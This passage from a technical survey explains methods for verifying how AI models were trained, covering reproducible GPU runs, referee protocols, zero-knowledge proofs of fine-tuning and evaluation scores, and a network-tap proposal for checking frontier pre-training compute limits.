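| Training data, training method and weights | which data the trainer used, and that chosen test data was not part of it |
| Weights, but not the training data | that chosen test data was not part of the training data |
| Access to the model's answers only | neither |

The protocol also assumes that the verifier has the starting weights. Like a quote for a single fine-tuning job, the certificate doesn't show what data those weights were trained on.

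The last row describes the company in the hospital example, which won't release its weights. The hospital couldn't check the certificate itself, so it would need an auditor whom the company trusted with the starting and final weights.

### Repeating the whole run on another GPU

An auditor who doesn't trust the trainer's machine can repeat the run on another one, but the results must match exactly across different hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieves this by recording how the trainer rounded its numbers. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. Rounding usually removes small differences between GPUs, except when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and down.

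Suppose the trainer and auditor both round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.499 and the auditor's computes 2.501, they round to 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But if the trainer gets 3.001 and the auditor gets 2.999, both already round to 3, and copying "down" would give the auditor 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values far enough from a whole number.

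With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights when training the image model ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 20 MB per training step. One pass over 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare took about 2,150 steps and produced roughly 43 GB of logs. The auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions in each step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones.

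The trainer and the auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they follow the differing hashes down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and a judge can settle the dispute by repeating that part of the run. The auditor repeats every training step, so no false step goes unchecked. This requires a complete second training run by an auditor who has both the data and the weights.

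The trainer could also cheat in the rounding log. If it knew which GPU the auditor would use, it could choose the rounding directions in the few close cases and keep whichever resulting model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because every such model still comes from the correct data and settings.

### Finding the first operation that differs

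If the hospital has two providers train the same model and their results differ, it still doesn't know which one is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with little computing power, which could be the hospital itself, can find out.

Suppose the run has 8,000 steps.

1. Each provider sends the referee 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge.
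2. The providers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. They then repeat the first 20 steps that differ and send a hash for each one. This identifies the first disputed step. Each provider has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run.
3. Each provider lists the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
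4. If one provider listed the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can tell from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs that one operation and sees who was right.

The last operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The hash of each training step is the Merkle root of that step's list of operations, so a provider can't change the list between steps 2 and 3.

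This works only if honest providers always get the same result from the same computation. To ensure that, Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, which slows training. Training a model with about one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B took 126% longer on an A100 with 80 GB, so having two providers each run that job would take about 4.5 times the computing time of a single ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation they verify.

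The guarantee requires at least one honest provider. If both were dishonest and agreed on the same false result, there would be no dispute to settle.

### Exact results on different chips

The library worked only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers, whereas large models train on many GPUs with less precise numbers. Several projects in 2026 addressed parts of this problem. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and in what order they add, so they can reproduce the GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU. The trainer doesn't have to change anything. This would suit a referee who has to repeat one multiplication.

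For training with 4-bit numbers, *CertiSum* (2026) identifies the sums that the hardware can compute without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter, and uses special routines to compute the rest exactly. The results were identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the work was divided differently among them. Training was often faster than with the 16-bit format BF16.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) lets outsiders repeat any step of a published pretraining run on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. It stresses that the "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software guarantees the same result only on the same machine. Because results match exactly across machines, an auditor can wait until the trainer has committed to the record, then choose steps at random and repeat them on a computer the trainer has never touched. This audit does not depend on an obfuscated program,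 but the auditor still sees the batches and weights it checks, as in proof-of-learning.

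## Zero-knowledge proofs about private weights and fine-tuning

Repeating a training step requires the weights and the batch, which many providers will never hand over. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service and can use them only through the company's interface. A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the hospital, without revealing the weights, that it had done the agreed fine-tuning, and the hospital would not have to trust a chip.

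### Turning a model into equations

These proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a prime of about 255 bits and turns one run of a language model into a proof roughly as follows.

1. The prover multiplies every weight by a fixed scale, rounds it to a whole number, and publishes a commitment to the resulting table of numbers.
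2. The prover runs the rounded model and commits to the output of every layer.
3. Operations that only multiply and add, such as matrix products, become equations between the committed tables.
4. Other operations, such as exponentials, become lookups. The prover shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public table, which the verifier can calculate independently.
5. The verifier works backwards from the final result. At each layer, the check replaces a claim about the layer's output with one claim about its weights and one about its input. The input is the output of the layer before, so the process repeats. The commitments settle the claims about the weights.

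The equations in step 3 rely on a method called sumcheck, which dates from the early 1990s. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 5 and weights 3 and 4, so that its output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The inputs become 2 + 3t, which is 2 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1, and the weights become 3 + t. Multiplying the lines gives:

g(t) = (2 + 3t)(3 + t) = 6 + 11t + 3t²

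- The prover sends g. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
- The verifier picks a random t, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 416.
- The prover uses the commitments to show that the two lines reach 32 and 13 at t = 10. Since 32 × 13 = 416, the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed an output of 27 would have to send a different formula, such as 6 + 12t + 3t², which gives 426 at t = 10. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of t, and the verifier chooses t from about 2^255 values. A longer list of numbers takes more rounds, but each round halves the list, so 4,096 inputs need 12 rounds. For a whole matrix product, the verifier first combines the rows and columns at random, which leaves one sum to verify. This step resembles Freivalds' check, except that the verifier never reads the matrices.

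This simple version would leak some information about the weights. The zero-knowledge version adds random numbers to the commitments and messages to prevent that.

Lookups are harder for softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, because it uses exponentials over a range of inputs too wide for a single table. The prover therefore splits each input into digits, looks up each digit in its own short table, and multiplies the results, using the rule e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 entries.

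### The proof covers a rounded copy

GPUs normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. Expressing all their rounding as equations would make the proof much larger, so Liang and colleagues convert the model to fixed-point numbers, as Tramèr and Boneh did in Slalom. Every number in the converted copy is a whole-number multiple of the same small fraction, and the proof is about this copy.

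With a scale of 16, for example, a weight of 0.32 becomes 5 and an input of 0.5 becomes 8. Their product, 40, stands for 40/256, or about 0.156, while the true product is 0.16. Real systems use much finer scales, but the copy's results still differ slightly from the GPU's.

The difference between fixed-point and floating-point results may be too small to matter when testing a finished model. During training, however, small differences can grow from step to step, as Jia and colleagues found with repeated runs. A proof about a fixed-point training run therefore does not show that a floating-point run on the same data would have produced the same weights. The developer can either release the model that the fixed-point run produced or let the proof accept small deviations at each step. Accepting deviations brings back the kind of tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning.

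Theorists are working on proofs that handle approximate arithmetic directly, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), but the systems built so far for language models use fixed-point numbers.

### Proving each training step

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes proofs that every update followed the declared procedure from proofs that certify only some property of the training or the result. The first kind can show which data went into the model, but it takes a lot of computation because each training step includes a forward pass, a backward pass that computes the gradients, and an update to the weights.

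The early systems handled only small models. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) produced proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) extended such proofs to neural networks with a system called Kaizen. It uses incrementally verifiable computation, in which each new proof also confirms the one before, so the verifier only has to check the last. Liang and colleagues collected figures on the computational overhead of these systems and two others.

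| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training iteration |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image model | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per training iteration |

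Confidential-DPproof is designed to show that a company added the noise required for differential privacy, a problem Ge and colleagues later solved with a TEE. Its auditor has to stay online for the full 100 hours. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit's two stages. The developer first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights, and auditors can later ask for proofs of other facts about the data or the model.

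Liao and colleagues made much larger models feasible by restricting what the training may change. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, proves LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W:

new layer = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights. The prover has far fewer updates to prove, but the proof must still cover the forward and backward passes through the whole model.

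On one A100 GPU, VeriLoRA took 122 seconds to prove a training step for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter OPT-13B. Verification took less than four seconds. These times exclude committing to the intermediate results, which took another 554 seconds for OPT-13B. Each step used a single training example, and VeriLoRA trained adapters only in each layer's value projections.

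For a run of 10,000 steps on OPT-13B, this gives:

- proofs: 10,000 × 249 s ≈ 29 days
- commitments: 10,000 × 554 s ≈ 64 days

Proving a fine-tuning run over 10,000 examples would take about 93 days on one GPU. The prover probably cannot reuse the commitments, because the intermediate results change at every step. It could divide the work among many GPUs, or prove only a random sample of the steps, as in a later proposal for pre-training. Even so, proving a small fine-tuning job would take far more computing than the training itself.

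### Binding the proof to a data policy

A proof that the provider computed each training step correctly does not help the hospital if the provider trained on the wrong records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) therefore ties the proof of each LoRA step to a committed dataset and to rules about its use.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a Merkle root of the dataset. Each leaf covers one example together with its source, its licence and the program that prepared it. The developer also publishes hashes of the base model and of a manifest, which lists the training settings and the data rules.
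2. The proof of each step shows that every example in the batch belongs to the committed dataset. The batches can come from a public random seed, which lets the verifier work out which examples were used, or the prover can keep the selection secret.
3. The proof also shows that the optimizer followed the settings in the manifest, within a stated tolerance, and that the step began with the weights from the previous one.
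4. The prover counts how many examples of each type the run has used and proves that the totals stay within the limits.
5. The prover folds all the step proofs into one, which covers the path from the base model to the finished one.

A hospital could require that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass come from medical records, and check this without learning which records the provider used. Because the final proof covers every update, it also rules out undeclared examples during fine-tuning, as long as the proof system is sound. This is a stronger guarantee than the checks of Choi and colleagues, which could miss a modest amount of additional data. But the proof cannot show that the labels are true, so a stolen record that the developer marks as licensed would pass. The base model's training data also remains unknown.

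Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds of proving time per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Folding the proofs for 10,000 steps into one took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and a laptop could check the final proof in 181 milliseconds. Hiding the selection of examples added 6.4% to the proving time. Fixed-point training raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

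These figures should be treated with caution. The description of the experiments does not name the base model or give its size. Each batch contained 64 examples, yet the reported time per step is about a seventh of what VeriLoRA needed for a single example on a 3-billion-parameter model. That would be plausible only if the base model was much smaller or the proof system far more efficient. The length of the runs is also unclear. One pass over the largest training mixture, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, would take 3,125 steps, but the paper reports epochs of 10,000 steps. The design is useful for showing what a proof about data should contain, but the results are weak evidence of how much time and computation such a proof would need.

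### Proving a score instead of a training run

Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished checkpoint performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. Their system, zkLLMPoT, works in this order.

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a piece of text, and the range of scores that would be acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
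3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the acceptable range.

The order of steps 2 and 3 stops the trainer from fitting the model to the test. Had the trainer seen the test sequences first, it could have trained on them and then committed to a model that scored well only on them. The test can be used only once, because the trainer has now seen the sequences and could use them to prepare its next checkpoint. In *Attestable Audits*, by contrast, the enclave kept the test secret from the company.

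Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which additional training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. If the hospital's provider promised a similar improvement, the hospital could choose some unpublished case notes and ask for proof that the model's loss on them was below 1.1. The hospital would have to show those notes to the provider. The same method can compare a model's loss on two groups of patients, or test whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

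The proof requires only forward passes, so the amount of computation it needs does not depend on how long the training took. The table gives the times for a single test sequence of 512 tokens.

| Model | Commitment, once per checkpoint | Proving | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s |
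| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving took 131 seconds and verification still took less than half a second. Computing the commitment would take about half an hour at the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

### What the timings cover

These proving times are sums of separate measurements, not timings of a complete proof about a real model. Liang and colleagues timed each main operation on made-up numbers in tables of the right size, then added the results, weighted by how often each model performs each operation. They measured the matrix products directly, but estimated some of the times for other operations from measurements at different sizes. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the total, and the rest comes from the linear layers, normalization, activation functions and attention. They state that their prototype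 can join the operations into one proof, but report no run in which it did so. A full run could take longer than the sum. Other programs on the same GPU also slowed some of their measurements by a factor of up to 70.

A sequence of 512 tokens is only about a page of text. At the same speed, proving the score on a test of 1,000 such sequences would take nearly 12 hours for Qwen2.5-1.5B and about a day and a half for the model with 13 billion parameters. Both times are still far less than 93 days, and the auditor could spread the work over several GPUs.

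Liang and colleagues describe their system, zkLLMPoT, as more efficient than Kaizen and the other earlier systems. The comparison is misleading because Kaizen proves that a training step took place and zkLLMPoT does not. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT gives no evidence of which data the trainer used. A provider could ignore the hospital's records, fine-tune on cancer notes bought elsewhere, and prove the same score. It could also commit to a stolen model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their ethics statement, where they warn against reading the certificate as a broader guarantee about a model's "safety, provenance, or fitness for a particular use".

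One of the measures they suggest does concern the training data. The auditor can submit a single record and use the model's loss on it as a sign of memorization, much as Choi and colleagues do. This is only weak statistical evidence, because a record with an ordinary loss may still have been in the training data, and a low loss may just mean that the text is easy to predict.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between the two approaches. It proves that the finished weights are close to the best possible ones for the training data. This ties the weights to a dataset without repeating the training steps, but it suits simple models with one clear optimum. Large neural networks usually have many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well.

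A proven score also applies only to the committed weights, so the provider could pass the test with one model and then serve a cheaper one. To rule this out, the provider would have to attach proof that its answers came from the committed weights, or serve the model from attested hardware as in *Attestable Audits*.

### A cheaper check for rented fine-tuning

*Trusting What You Cannot See* rejects zero-knowledge proofs for commercial fine-tuning because they are too slow. In its own system, AFTUNE, the provider keeps a detailed record of the run, and a TEE on an ordinary CPU repeats the parts that the client selects.

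1. The provider divides the run into blocks. One block might cover four of the model's layers for eight training steps.
2. During training, the provider saves whatever crosses the edges of a block. Between groups of layers these are the intermediate results and gradients, and between groups of steps they are the weights and the optimizer state. It sends the client hashes of all of them.
3. After the run, the client chooses some blocks without having told the provider which ones it would pick.
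4. The TEE loads a block, compares the saved data with the hashes, repeats the calculation, and tests whether the results match within a tolerance. The client learns only whether the block passed.

The weights stay with the provider, and the main training runs on normal GPUs. A block also fits in the 16 GB of protected memory in the researchers' server, which was too small to hold a whole language model during training. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so a provider that falsifies one block must either leave an arithmetic inconsistency somewhere or carry the false values into the next block.

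AFTUNE's recording made full fine-tuning 14% to 36% slower and LoRA fine-tuning 14% to 17% slower for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. LoRA fine-tuning of the larger model with recording took about 91 seconds for 2,048 examples, while VeriLoRA needed more than 13 minutes to commit to and prove a single example on a model of similar size. The machines were different, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. AFTUNE's main practical burden is storage, since full fine-tuning produced 131 to 315 GB of saved data for every 2,048 examples.

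The chance that random checks catch a cheating provider depends on how much it falsified. Checking ten of 1,000 blocks at random finds a false one about 65% of the time if 100 are false, but only 1% if one is. A client who mainly fears altered training data can do better by checking the first group of layers at every step, because that is where the records enter the model.

AFTUNE has two weaknesses that a zero-knowledge proof of every step could avoid. Its tolerance for rounding leaves a provider some room to alter the weights, and the TEE that performs the checks is in the provider's building. The paper's threat model excludes attacks on TEEs, so a provider that extracted an attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could report that any block had passed.

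## A proposal to verify frontier pre-training with network taps

So far, researchers have tested zero-knowledge proofs of training only on small models and small fine-tuning jobs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* calls small adapters such as LoRA the natural starting point. Pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, changes every weight at every step. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) describe how a developer might prove facts about a pre-training run on thousands of GPUs. They have measured a few parts of the design, but nobody has built the whole system.

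### Rules that depend on self-reporting

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A US executive order used 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Regulators depend on developers to report these operation counts and have no technical means of checking them.

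Governments that sign a treaty would have even less reason to believe each other's reports. Peigné and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime, and argue that a verification method for AI must exist before negotiations begin. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from Amodo, which builds verification prototypes, lists claims the two countries might want to check, including that training uses the agreed code and data.

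The developer in these cases often owns the data centre, so an attestation quote from its servers is weak evidence after TEE.fail.

### The protocol

1. The developer writes a precise description of one training step, including the model's layers, the rounding rules, the order of the data and the messages between servers. It then publishes a single commitment: H(H(description) || root of the dataset || root of the starting weights). The description stays secret.
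2. The auditor installs network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on the links between servers.
3. The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset. The developer performs one training step on them and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the description.
4. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, while the taps hash the traffic.
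5. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes the record, and then reveals a random number that selects the steps and values to check. The auditor committed to this number before training, so neither side can adjust the selection.
6. For each selected step, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs, and proves that the selected values are correct and match the published hashes.

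The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds. The auditor never sees the data or the weights.

Suppose a tiny model has two layers, each on its own server. The first server receives the inputs 2 and 3, multiplies them by the weights 4 and 1, and sends the sum of the products, 11, to the second. If the auditor selects this value, the developer must prove that the inputs and weights match their Merkle roots, that 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11, and that 11 appears at the right place in the tap's record of the message.

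### Why the auditor needs its own record

Without the last of those checks, every hash would come from the developer, which could train the real model on forbidden data and publish hashes for an imaginary run on permitted data. The proofs would pass if the invented values were consistent with each other. The tap prevents this by recording what the servers actually sent. It also counts their exchanges, so extra training steps show up as extra traffic.

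A developer could start with network cards that have their own processors and sign a hash of the traffic. Peigné and colleagues accept this for early use but consider it weaker than a tap the auditor owns, because an attacker might alter the card's firmware or tamper with the card in the supply chain. Their security analysis of the physical tap doesn't cover a tap that is compromised or rigged to help the developer.

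The proposed tap doesn't exist yet. It would have an open, formally verified design and hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The researchers say the central open engineering problem is working out which bytes on the wire correspond to which numbers in the model. NVIDIA's communication library arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, and some messages contain partial sums instead of the values that the developer hashed.

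*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that taps between AI chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key. Sharing the key could weaken the developer's protection against intruders.

### Proving what the GPU computed

Peigné and colleagues want to prove the floating-point calculation itself, whereas the zero-knowledge systems in the previous section prove statements about a fixed-point copy of the model. The GPU does the training step, and a program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine only checks the GPU's results. The program splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, treats these as whole numbers, and checks that the GPU rounded as the hardware should. They estimate that checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

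Freivalds' check would be much cheaper, but it rejects correct results once rounding is involved. The program instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of most matrix products. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance of missing them all is:

0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20

If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of missing it rises to about 63%.

Each type of GPU adds and rounds in its own way, so each would need its own set of equations. The Hawkeye project reproduced NVIDIA's matrix multiplications, which suggests that researchers can work out these rules. The backward pass is more uncertain. Kaizen proved training steps for an image model, but in fixed-point arithmetic. Nobody has done the same in floating point, even for a language model with one million parameters. Peigné and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan and say a fundamental obstacle would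 force them to redesign the protocol.

### Enforcing a limit on compute

A developer could also commit in advance to a maximum amount of compute. Every proof would then include a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

With a limit of 10^25 operations and 10^20 per step, the developer could not produce a valid proof for step 100,001.

A developer that wants to exceed the limit has to misreport the size of the model, the number of steps or the amount of data. A larger model has weight matrices of the wrong shape, which a single check of the weights should reveal. The tap counts the steps. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks catch it with probability:

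P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to detect the use of twice the declared data 99% of the time, while detecting 10% extra data takes 49 checks. Peigné and colleagues estimate that all the checks needed to verify a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Verifying a claim about content, such as that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of records, would take many more checks, because the claim can be violated without changing the size of anything.

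The starting weights are a serious weakness in this scheme. The developer commits to them, but the base protocol doesn't show where they came from. A developer could train for months before the taps are installed and present the result as its starting weights, and the earlier training would not be counted. Peigné and colleagues leave this problem to a later upgrade. Choi and colleagues' public procedure for choosing the starting weights might solve it.

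### Measured and estimated costs

The figures below are for a $100 million run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Item | Overhead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | estimated, for software still to be optimized |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | 81 TB, under 0.1% | calculated |
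| Proofs for the auditor | about 0.33% | estimated |
| Total | about 2–10% | mostly estimated |

The first item is the largest. Peigné and colleagues measured this slowdown on one server with eight H100s, and it grew with sequence length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. This is far less than the slowdown from Verde, whose library had to produce the same results on different types of GPU.

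The overhead for a frontier run may still exceed 8.2%. Developers usually split each layer of a very large model across the GPUs in a server, which must add up their partial results. The settings that made these sums repeatable reduced communication speed by 64% to 89% for large messages. The paper says in one place that this could add 6% to 10% to the time for each step, and in another that the effect is probably small. The researchers propose writing special software to avoid the slowdown.

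Keeping training repeatable could also be difficult. In a discussion of a similar design on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a single unpredictable software component prevents exact repetition, and that any update can introduce one. The developer would have to freeze all its software or keep retesting it.

The storage figure covers only the weights. One copy takes 810 GB, so keeping a copy from every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 81,000 TB. In practice the developer would delete old copies. The auditor would have to make its checks before the copies were deleted, or the developer would have to recreate the old steps from occasional checkpoints, which must also include the optimizer state.

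The proofs cost so little because the auditor checks few steps in full. The budget of about $326,000 pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or several layers, and only ten complete steps. A complete step costs about $14,000 to prove, so checking 1,000 would cost $14 million, more than the rest of the system. Even then, the auditor would miss a single false step among 100,000 with 99% probability.

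Undeclared data may be easier to find, because checking whether a batch came from the committed dataset takes little compute. If five batches were undeclared, an auditor that used all 10,000 of the single-operation checks for this would still miss all five at least 59% of the time.

### The earlier estimate of 500,000

Peigné and colleagues compare their figure of 2% to 10% with an earlier estimate, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Most of the difference comes from checking a random sample instead of every multiplication. For one step of the 405-billion-parameter model, this reduces the number of equations from about 5.5 × 10^18 to 2.6 × 10^13. At the billion equations per second they assume for 1,024 GPUs, the proving time falls from 174 years to about seven hours.

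The training step itself takes about a second. Even with sampling inside each step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. The proposal therefore uses spot checks instead of a proof of the whole run, which is a sensible choice for a regulator who mainly wants to catch large violations. The researchers have yet to test their assumptions about the proving speed and the 90 equations per operation.

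### How much frontier training it excludes

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialized parts, chosen according to the data, so the proof would also have to cover these choices. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. The design also excludes runs spread over several data centres, partly because different organizations may control the links between them.

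Peigné and colleagues say that pre-training takes more compute than any other stage, but they don't estimate what share of frontier training their design would cover. Of the three large models they give as examples, only Llama 3.1, from 2024, is dense, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use mixtures of experts. Peigné and colleagues also describe mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning as increasingly important for the most capable models. The design would therefore probably not cover the full training of any leading model in 2026, though it might cover the pre-training of some.

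The taps also miss traffic inside a server, where GPUs communicate over NVLink. If a model's layers are split among the GPUs in a server, the auditor would have no independent record of the data those GPUs send each other. The researchers suggest that confidential GPUs might one day hash this traffic, but current ones don't provide the necessary interface or speed.

Hardware faults could cause false alarms. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and a run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 of these faults. The auditor can't tell a single fault from a deliberate change, so a cheating developer could blame some of its changes on the hardware.

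Taps can't record traffic in a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, and suggest using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images can also help, but a developer might hide a data centre underground or spread its training over many small sites.

### Taps or special chips

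Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029. They say chips built for verification would take six to ten years to design, test, manufacture, certify and install throughout the data centres, but they give no source for this estimate. The comparison also favours their approach, because it sets the time needed for a proof of concept against the time until regulators could use the chips.

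The argument for special chips is that they can record their own work, which verifiers using taps have to infer from outside. Baker and colleagues say that features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and that some, such as secure boot, are already common. Such features could also cover the traffic inside a server that a tap misses. But governments may not trust the manufacturers, and older chips might have to be replaced.

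In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that taps can be added to any existing AI data centre. Baker and colleagues agree about simpler taps, but say that recording all traffic between chips would require redesigning some of the surrounding hardware. Keeping the margin of error small might also require one device per chip, and NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

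Simpler hardware may not take six to ten years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verifying AI work in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. It describes a scheme with narrow-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

Taps can also work without zero-knowledge proofs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes repeating randomly chosen work on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

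Repeating the computation avoids the unsolved problem of proving floating-point training, but the developer's code and data must be loaded onto a computer that the other side also relies on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may come to guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep its code and data secret. Both approaches need taps, commitments and random checks, so most of the work on taps would still be useful if the proofs turned out to be impractical.

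As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the proposal. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, where Peigné works, on proving how much compute a training run used. The report treats evidence about training as a direction for future research, to come after the easier task of proving which finished model is running.

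One of the proposal's co-authors has since asked for about $8,000 a month to continue the theoretical work. In the request, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), the applicant says the most likely failure is that no protocol will be both secure and affordable.
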